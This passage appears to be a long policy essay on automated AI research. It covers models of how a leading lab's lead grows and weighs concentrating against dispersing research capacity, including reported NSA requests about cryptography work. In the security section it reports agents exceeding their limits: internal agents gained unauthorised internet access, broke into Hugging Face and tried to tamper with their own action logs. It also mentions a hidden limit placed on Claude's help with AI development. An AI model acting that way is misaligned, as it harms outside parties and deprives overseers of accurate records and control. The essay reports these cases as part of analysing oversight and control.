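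If the gap between projects stayed fixed, rivals three to six months apart would both take part in a two-year transition, while a two-month transition would have a single winner. But the gap can change during the transition, since a leader's better models may help it pull further ahead, or its rivals may learn from its results and narrow the gap.

### How lumpy are AI services?

Soon after Drexler's report appeared, Hanson returned to the subject in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that Drexler's argument was about the lumpiness of tasks, while his own had been about the lumpiness of innovation. Tasks are lumpy if one large system does them much more efficiently than many small ones. A company with such a system could dominate without making a breakthrough.

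Some of Drexler's critics expected progress to come in large jumps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted that in computer vision and language, systems trained as a whole had beaten systems built from separate parts. He expected that once someone could make a unified agent, it would outperform a collection of services at most tasks.

Hanson thought this resembled Marx and Engels's mistaken expectation that capitalism would produce a few giant firms, which did not happen in most industries. Economists explain the size of firms partly by the choice between making something and buying it. A firm does a job itself when the job needs tight coordination with its main decisions, or when it can't write a workable contract with a supplier. Otherwise buying is usually cheaper. Hanson added that some rules make firms larger than efficiency requires, for example because the fixed cost of complying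 is harder for a small firm to bear.

The blogger Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson had also criticised, replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias. He was about 85 per cent confident that Drexler was close enough to right about modularity, but only about 55 per cent confident that human oversight would be fast enough to compete with unified agents. He thought the disagreement was less about views on big business than about whether past software is a good guide to AI.

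Shah was closer to right about tasks, since research agents now run on general models rather than a separate tool for each task. Hanson's point about buying still holds because small companies can rent these models, though the contracts forbid them from building competing models.

### A simple model of the gap

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Two groups do AI research, and each makes progress at its own speed, in points of capability per month. The follower also learns from the leader, which closes a fixed share *k* of the gap each month:

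monthly change in the gap = (leader's speed − follower's speed) − *k* × gap

The gap stops changing when the two parts are equal, so it settles at (leader's speed − follower's speed) / *k*. If the leader gains 1 point a month, the follower gains 0.6, and *k* is 0.1, the gap settles at 4 points. The follower then gets 0.6 points a month from its own research and 0.4 from the leader's, so it advances as fast as the leader, four months behind.

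The table shows where the gap settles when research speeds up. The last column shows how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader then stopped.

| Case | Gap (points) | Lag (months) | Time to catch a halted leader (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Both groups work five times faster | 20 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Both groups work five times faster, and so does diffusion | 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
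| Only the leader works five times faster | 44 | 8.8 | 21 |

When both groups speed up, the capability gap grows fivefold but the lag stays at four months. Someone who wants a particular capability still waits four months for the follower's version, but someone competing directly with the leader, for instance in cybersecurity, faces a capability lead five times as large.

A follower needs longer than its initial lag to catch a leader that stops, because it has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model with the same kind of diffusion. Its follower starts six months behind, initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, and takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops. With as much compute as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario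 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so both are judgments rather than measurements.

The spread of findings may also affect how fast groups choose to work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several companies that publish every finding immediately. In the model, none of them can get ahead, so they have less reason to race and they slow down.

### Whether diffusion would speed up too

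In the table, the lag shrinks only if diffusion gets faster. Automation should speed up some kinds of diffusion. Agents can read a new paper, write the missing code and test the method on a small model, often within a day. They also make it easier to collect and check another model's answers for distillation.

Other kinds depend on people and equipment. Researchers will not change jobs five times as often because their agents work faster, and developers still have to wait for the next large run to use a new training method.

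Diffusion will therefore probably speed up, but by less than research does. If both groups worked five times faster and *k* doubled, the gap would settle at 10 points and the lag at two months. The follower would get each new capability sooner after the leader than it does now, but would be further behind at any given time.

The same change in capability can look large or small depending on the scale used to measure it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of chess programs, which improve roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A gap could therefore hold steady on one scale while growing on another. Measuring the leader's advantage as a lag in time avoids this problem.

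### Returns to research effort

The simple model takes each group's speed as given. In automated research, speed would depend partly on capability, because better AI systems are better researchers. Economists describe this feedback with a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*.

Once AI does all the research, better software lets a company run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. They improve the software further. But each improvement is usually harder to find than the one before. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on an intelligence explosion, combine the two effects in a formula:

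growth rate of software quality = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Here *A* is software quality and *c* is a constant. λ measures how strongly extra research labour raises progress, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β. If *r* is above 1, the extra labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if *r* is below 1, it slows.

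In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate *r* in three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

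This calculation assumes full automation, which no company has reached, and no shortage of compute or data. The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes the possibility that progress would fade.

Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some of the progress they attribute to research may have come from the extra chips, which would make their estimate of *r* too high. On the other hand, most estimates of *r* could be too low because they leave out post-training and better tools for agents. Ho and Whitfill also estimated research labour from the number of people who published papers in a field, which is a rough measure.

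The average λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. According to Ord, the usual assumption is that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

### What r means for a lead

Suppose two groups have the same number of chips and don't learn from each other, but the leader's software is twice as good. While people do all the research and both groups have equal staffs, the follower's software improves faster in percentage terms because the follower still has easier ideas to find. With a β of 1.01, it improves about twice as fast as the leader's, so the leader's proportional advantage shrinks.

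Full automation changes this, because the follower's weaker software now also gives it only half as much research labour. With a λ of 1.40, this cuts its software's growth rate to 38 per cent of what it would otherwise be. The easier ideas no longer make up for the loss, so the follower's software improves only 76 per cent as fast as the leader's, and the lead grows by itself. If *r* were below 1, the easier ideas would outweigh the shortage of labour, and the proportional lead would shrink even after automation.

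The leader's software can pull further ahead even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, three months later. At the start, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. By the time the leader's progress is ten times as fast as at the start, its software is about 11 times as good as the follower's. In the last three months, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in about 16 months at the original pace.

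An *r* above 1 is therefore enough to turn a steady lag into a growing gap. Diffusion could still limit the gap, but only if it sped up along with the research.

### Two models of acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, July 2026, revised September) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. It tests this by comparing successive models to see how much more productive a company's research becomes when its model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

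They calculate that a gain of 15 per cent per point would be enough. They estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 per cent per point. This estimate spreads the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Staff probably overestimated their gain, so 9 per cent is likely too high. But it is an average, and newer models may add more per point than older ones did.

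The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that methods become three times as efficient each year and that research inputs also triple. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. If only that figure changed, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and AI research would already have passed it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's nine contributors wrote on METR's website that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

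The paper also allows that progress may accelerate in only some abilities. AI may improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but slowly at choosing research directions. A leader could then open a wide gap in software and mathematics while staying close to its rivals in other areas.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, revised July 2026) models the whole economy. In the model, research in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. Nobody expects infinite growth, so the model must stop matching the world by that point.

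Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. This figure assumes that the tasks people still do never slow down the rest. If they do, AI-driven growth could trail off unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

Neither paper models competing AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues' equations can describe a whole economy or a single firm, but not a firm with a rival. In discussing consequences, they warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power, but they do not derive this from their model. Davidson and colleagues divide their economy into sectors, and its growth could be just as explosive with one AI company as with fifty. Both papers help to show whether progress will speed up, but not how the gains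 would be divided between groups.

### Which feedback loops a company can keep private

Better AI can speed up AI progress in several ways, and some of them help competitors too. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research institute Forethought, describes three feedback loops, in which AI can improve software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. Forethought estimates a probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

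A company can keep its software improvements to itself and use them almost immediately. The other two loops are slower because factories take years to build. Their improvements are also harder to keep private, because a chipmaker that develops a better chip normally sells it to several AI companies. The richest customers can buy the most chips, but their rivals get the same technology. Google is a partial exception, since it designs its own AI chips.

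Forethought is therefore least sure about the loop that would most favour a single leader. In Davidson and colleagues' calibration, which is consistent with this, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods.

A better model also brings in money to buy more chips, which creates another feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues think such effects already operate within individual firms. This loop would widen a lead even if *r* were below 1, because the leader would be adding compute as well as ideas.

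### The time each improvement takes

Ord expects faster self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all contest more likely. But he thinks the acceleration is limited by the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. This can be seconds for a change to an agent's instructions, months for a new way to train a model, or decades for a new method of making chips. Capability could grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time fell quickly towards zero, and Ord thinks it will probably reach a minimum above zero. After that, progress could accelerate only if each generation brought a larger percentage improvement than the one before.

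Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation will instead bring the same percentage improvement. Progress would then start at the pace of human research and speed up as AI takes over, because each generation would take less time. Once the generation time stopped falling, progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate. It would level off as the systems approached some ceiling, such as the best performance possible on the available chips.

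If a follower goes through the same phases as the leader a few months later, the gap between them would widen most while the generation time was falling. A three-month lag puts the follower one generation behind when each generation takes three months, and three generations behind when each takes one month. The leader's proportional advantage would stop growing during the steady phase, and the follower would catch up when the leader levelled off. That might be too late to matter if the leader had already used its advantage to win most customers or buy most of the chips.

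### Why the leader may slow down first

A leader usually hits a bottleneck first. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code, where agents can at most double the speed if the code now runs at 50 per cent of the best possible speed. A leader that has reached 90 per cent has little left to gain, while a follower at 50 per cent can still nearly double its speed. The same applies to data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. The first company to use up the useful text will have to find a substitute, which others can then copy.

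A shortage of compute may slow everyone down, but the leader usually has the most chips and can still run more experiments than its rivals. Followers therefore benefit from a bottleneck mainly when it comes from the technology itself, rather than from a shortage of a resource the leader has more of.

Followers can also avoid repeating some of the leader's failed experiments. Karpathy's agent tried 700 changes to find 20 good ones, so another group that received the list of 20 could skip the 680 failures. The saving is much larger for training runs that cost millions of dollars. But followers benefit only if they find out what worked, and companies publish less about their largest models than Karpathy did about his small one.

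Selling a research tool helps followers directly. Suppose that, in the simple model, the leader works five times faster and sells a weaker version of its agents that makes the follower three times faster. The gap then settles at 32 points instead of 44, and the lag at 6.4 months instead of 8.8. If the leader sold its agents at full strength, the lag would return to four months.

The leader could also spend the money from these sales on chips. And it may need the revenue less than this argument assumes, because frontier companies pay for most of their development with investors' money. A company that could persuade investors to wait might keep its best research agents private for some time.

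Competition has so far brought released models closer together. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied rankings from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Developers improved more in categories where they were behind. The top of the rankings became more crowded, and usage spread across more developers. Raman and colleagues show that diminishing returns can produce this pattern, since a developer that is behind gains more from the same investment.

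These results are evidence against one company simply pulling far ahead of the others. But they cover only released models, and people's preferences between answers are a weak indicator of how well a model does AI research.

### How to tell a widening lead from a stable one

The published lag is the easiest measure to track, but it can mislead just after research speeds up. Suppose the leader in the simple model doubles its speed, much as METR found at Anthropic. The table shows how the lag changes if the follower also doubles its speed and if it does not.

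| Months after the speed-up | Lag if both groups double their speed | Lag if only the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Eventually | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The lag falls at first in both cases, even though the gap is growing. The follower is still learning from advances the leader made at its old, slower pace, and a bigger gap gives it more to learn. An observer could therefore mistake the start of a runaway lead for followers catching up.

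After six months the two cases differ by only 1.4 months. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models had an uncertainty range of more than four months, so the lags measured in 2026 are too imprecise to tell the two cases apart. A lag that rose well above its old level and stayed there for a year would be much better evidence of a widening lead, provided the dates used to measure it include each company's period of private use.

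Recording how long competitors take to reproduce particular advances would also help, because it measures diffusion directly. DeepSeek took four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Z.ai took about five to match some of the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. If research becomes twice as fast, a delay of the same length leaves followers twice as far behind, so these delays would have to fall by half for followers to keep up.

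Companies hold most of the other evidence. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research, a figure that would be more useful for comparing competitors if other companies published their own using the same method. If the share rose at all of them together, they would probably all be speeding up, but if it rose at only one, that company would be the most likely to pull ahead. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and agents, which would allow better estimates of *r*.

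The most direct test would be to give a company's private model and the best model on sale the same research tasks and compute, and to repeat the comparison with each new generation. If the private model's advantage grew each time, outside groups would be falling behind even if the published lag did not change.

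## Arguments for concentrating or dispersing research capacity

Even if trailing groups can keep up with the leader, governments might not want them to. Drexler left open whether policy should concentrate capabilities, which would make central control easier, or divide them among organisations that depend on one another and can see what the others are doing.

### Dividing the work so that groups need one another

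Drexler does not describe the divided arrangement in detail, but one organisation might run the data centre while others wrote the training code, supplied the data and tested the finished model. None of them could produce a new model alone, whereas competing companies that can each do everything do not need one another and cannot stop one another. The data centre's operator would know how much compute each training run used, so it would notice if the developers secretly began a much larger one, and it could switch the run off. The testers would receive the model's parameters and could refuse to approve it.

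Parts of this arrangement already exist. Cursor built Composer with Moonshot's model and Fireworks' infrastructure, but the companies worked together for commercial reasons, not to inspect one another. METR inspected Anthropic's research, but Anthropic did not need METR's approval to continue, and Anthropic could remove evidence from the published assessment. If Anthropic had needed that approval to start its next training run, METR could have withheld it until Anthropic agreed to let it publish more.

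Automation weakens this kind of dependence. Agents have already written training frameworks that used to take large teams, so a developer that falls out with its software supplier may soon be able to replace it. A partner keeps its influence only if it holds something that agents cannot reproduce quickly, such as a large cluster of chips or the legal power to approve work. Partners might also merge, or agree not to scrutinise each other's work closely. Any organisation that can stop dangerous work can also stop useful work, or charge for letting it continue.

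### Fewer developers to oversee

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else. Regulators would then have only one developer to watch, and it would have no competitors to race against and could maintain very tight security.

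Oversight takes a lot of skilled work. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic alone, and at that pace a team could examine fewer than five companies a year. Having more developers also raises the chance of an accident. If each of twenty developers had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one accident in a given year would be 33 per cent.

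This calculation treats all accidents as equally bad. If one of twenty similar companies lost control of its AI systems, the other nineteen would have comparable systems to respond with, but nobody would have them if the only developer lost control. Inspectors of a single project would also have nothing to compare it with, and a government that relied on the project might be reluctant to shut it down.

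### Less racing

One argument for concentrating research capacity is that a company with close competitors may cut short its safety tests for fear of falling behind, while a developer without them could stop for six months and still be first.

Time to think will matter more if progress speeds up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They use the example to argue that institutions should prepare in advance, but it also supports giving somebody the power to slow progress.

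A national project would end competition only within one country. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might attack first or threaten to. A government that merged its AI companies could appear to be seeking such a lead. An international project would avoid this problem if all the major powers joined, but each member would need a way to check that the others had no secret programme. Chan and colleagues recommend funding research into such methods, which suggests that governments cannot yet rely on them.

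Concentration is also not the only way to reduce racing, since companies that publish all their findings slow down too in Gan's model.

### Security and misuse

A thief needs to break into only one of the groups that hold a secret, so each additional group adds another target. A single project could also run its most sensitive research on networks with no outside connection, which few universities could do. Chan and colleagues suggest using such networks for some automated research.

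However, a thief who got into a single project would find everything in one place. Protection against outsiders also does not guarantee control over the agents inside. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A single project would have the same need to contain its agents, which might be more capable than OpenAI's were.

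The case for limiting access is stronger for some capabilities than for others. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine must be manufactured and given to patients one at a time. The danger therefore grows as more groups become able to design viruses, even if nearly all of them are responsible. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. Governments could therefore restrict certain biological capabilities without restricting AI research as a whole. But a group that can train strong general models could probably restore a capability that another group had removed, so it is hard to restrict one without the other.

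### Checks on power

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry as much about the people who control very capable AI as about AI escaping human control. They want governments to act early because an extreme concentration of power could be hard to reverse. They propose spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries.

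Chan and colleagues argue that existing institutions might not be enough to restrain an organisation with far better AI than everyone else. Courts, legislatures, companies and states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the rest. Such an organisation's legal obligations might stay the same but become unenforceable. Chan and colleagues think spreading AI capabilities could help preserve these checks.

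In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier and on what. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that centralising access can therefore seem reasonable. His example of the problem is the hidden limit that Anthropic placed on Claude's help with AI development. He thinks the main problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. He considers many of these companies' leaders thoughtful, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system".

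Wide access to a model gives outsiders limited power, because the model's owner can withdraw it. Defense One (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Claude Mythos. According to an official cited by the Economist, the agency's red teams, which simulate attacks to find weaknesses, had been authorised to use the model only through Anthropic's partner programme. A university could lose access in the same way. Spreading chips and data centres would therefore be a stronger check on concentration than spreading subscriptions.

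Spreading a dangerous capability does not always create a check on its use. A second company that can design a virus does not stop the first from designing one, whereas a court can overturn a government's decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal partly reflects this, since it spreads chips and data centres among democracies rather than all states.

### Scrutiny and variety

Konwinski also thinks dispersal would make AI safer. He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants more of the best researchers to study the most capable AI.

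Only a few companies make large airliners, yet flying became very safe because investigators can examine the wreckage after a crash and regulators can ground an aircraft. Good scrutiny of AI research may therefore depend more on access and legal powers than on the number of developers. But inspectors also need expertise, and they may not know what to look for if nobody outside the frontier AI companies has ever trained a large model.

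Many independent groups can also try more varied ideas. At a single company, a researcher with an unusual idea has to persuade the people who allocate the compute. If ten groups each have an independent 20 per cent chance of backing the idea, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. Konwinski concedes that an open project could not match the largest companies' budgets, but he expects scarcity to push its researchers towards designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. Having many groups helps less if they all rent the same model.

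Supporters of dispersal often point to the history of computing. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes how computers in the 1960s were large machines from companies such as IBM, while a group of Californian enthusiasts wanted small, cheap ones that could decentralise power. Konwinski points to the internet, whose designers chose open protocols that anyone could build on.

Using a given level of AI has become cheap, much as owning a computer did. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens at its release in late 2022, and that by March 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. But Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. A student who needed only open protocols and a cheap computer to build a website could not train such a model, even with every frontier company's code.

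### Control inside a company

Many companies could stay independent of one another while each came under the control of a few people. A frontier company now needs a large staff to train and release a model, and any employee might object, resign or warn a regulator. If agents took over the work, there would be no employees doing it who could object. Suppose an executive wanted a model that secretly favoured the executive's interests when it advised customers and governments. If people did the work, one employee would have to prepare the training data and another would review the change. An executive with sole control of the agents could have them do both tasks.

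Competition may push every company to concentrate control internally, even if no one plans it. Agents cost less than researchers, and as agents improve, the people who check their work slow it down. A company that keeps its staff for oversight may lose to one that does not. Competition still limits what a company can do to its customers.

Automation also removes a practical reason to delegate. Managers leave many decisions to specialists because they cannot absorb everything the specialists know, but AI systems could gather and analyse that knowledge for a single decision-maker.

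Even a well-intentioned executive would be a weak point, because one person is easier to threaten, bribe or replace than a thousand. A government or faction that seized a company staffed by human researchers would need many of them to cooperate, while an automated company would keep running for whoever controlled its accounts.

Control may not narrow this far. A researcher who directs many agents produces more, so companies may want to hire more researchers for a while. People may also keep making the most important decisions. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points out that if compute stays scarce, companies will still have to argue internally over which research gets it, and that such arguments are much harder to automate than coding. Some executives may hold back because they see that they could lose control next.

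Companies could also use agents to strengthen oversight, for example by having them audit decisions and report misconduct. But agents are poor auditors of the executives they answer to, so they would be a better safeguard if a board, regulator or outside auditor controlled them. Chan and colleagues add that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee and that the problem of using AI for oversight remains unsolved.

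### Public compute and outside access

Public computing centres let academics run larger experiments without joining a company. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, using government machines and donations from companies. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It has roughly 2 per cent of the computing power of Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for larger centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. A centre of that size could support serious work on large models, though academics would have to share it with companies.

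Matching a frontier company would cost far more, since a one-gigawatt data centre costs about twenty times what non-defence US agencies allocated to academic AI research in 2021. Konwinski proposes a research commons combining public money, donations and help from companies. Participants at the Open Frontier meeting resolved to build it, but Konwinski does not say what it would cost.

Academics could also benefit from early access to companies' best models. Anthropic gives between 150 and 200 organisations early access to Mythos through its partner programme, Project Glasswing, but not for studying how to train or oversee AI. A similar programme for AI researchers would shorten the period in which only a company's staff can use its best model.

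Governments can widen or narrow access to AI models. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials cited security, but a university without approval would have had to wait for the wider release.

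### Reporting on internal automation

Governments cannot judge whether to encourage dispersal if they do not know how quickly the leading companies are progressing. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". It compares the public to someone at the roadside who may not notice the difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300.

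California, New York and the European Union all adopted transparency rules for frontier AI in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, existing mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify what the company must measure. Figures that companies publish voluntarily only partly fill this gap.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to file standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities improve, and how the companies decide to expand their internal use of a model. Companies would also report incidents involving their internal AI systems. Governments could go further and have outside experts test models before internal deployment, or place auditors inside companies. American nuclear and banking regulators already supervise companies in comparable ways.

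Such rules could reveal a widening lead or a shrinking research staff while there was still time to respond, though they would not give anyone else a better model. They might also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. Chan and colleagues would limit the strictest rules to companies at the frontier of automated research or above a capability threshold, which would spare most universities and startups. They also warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favoured.

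### A single national or international project

The Multinational AGI Consortium remains a proposal. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop artificial general intelligence. By December 2026 neither idea had led to a unified project, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still developing their models separately.

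The Trump administration has created a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that does not build models itself. In October 2026 the president chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

A national project would be hard to set up alongside the existing companies, which already invest so much that the government would probably have to take over their chips and staff. Automation could make such a takeover easier, because the government would need fewer researchers to agree to it. It would also make the takeover more dangerous, because fewer people could refuse to cooperate if the government misused the project.

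### The NSA and research on encryption

A government can also concentrate research by asking most researchers to stop. On 3 December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

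VandeHei (2026) gives a similar account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei reports that the administration asked for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company complied.

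On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed claims that it had asked for a pause. The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December does not mention a pause. Even without a pause, the safeguards that both companies are adding to their models may make it harder for independent cryptographers to do similar research.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart. Secrecy may be necessary to hide a weakness from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats all companies equally, which is the danger Chan and colleagues describe.

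The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes between being careful about what to disclose and slowing down discovery. She argues that people can trust modern cryptography largely because independent researchers have spent decades trying to break it, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.

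Her distinction fits what Anthropic did that week. On 30 November it published AI-discovered results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption methods. Goldwasser explains that the new attack would need astronomically large quantum computers to threaten systems now in use, so publishing it put few people at risk. Anthropic's separate findings about weaknesses in current encryption could be more useful to an attacker, and the company withheld them.

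Withholding a method can still gain useful time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to safer encryption in the first half of 2027. DeepSeek and Z.ai took about four or five months to match earlier advances. If a competitor took that long after the announcement to find similar weaknesses, it would have them by April or May. Pausing research instead would leave less for a thief to steal, but the companies would also find fewer weaknesses before others did, and organisations that depend on the old encryption would get less warning.
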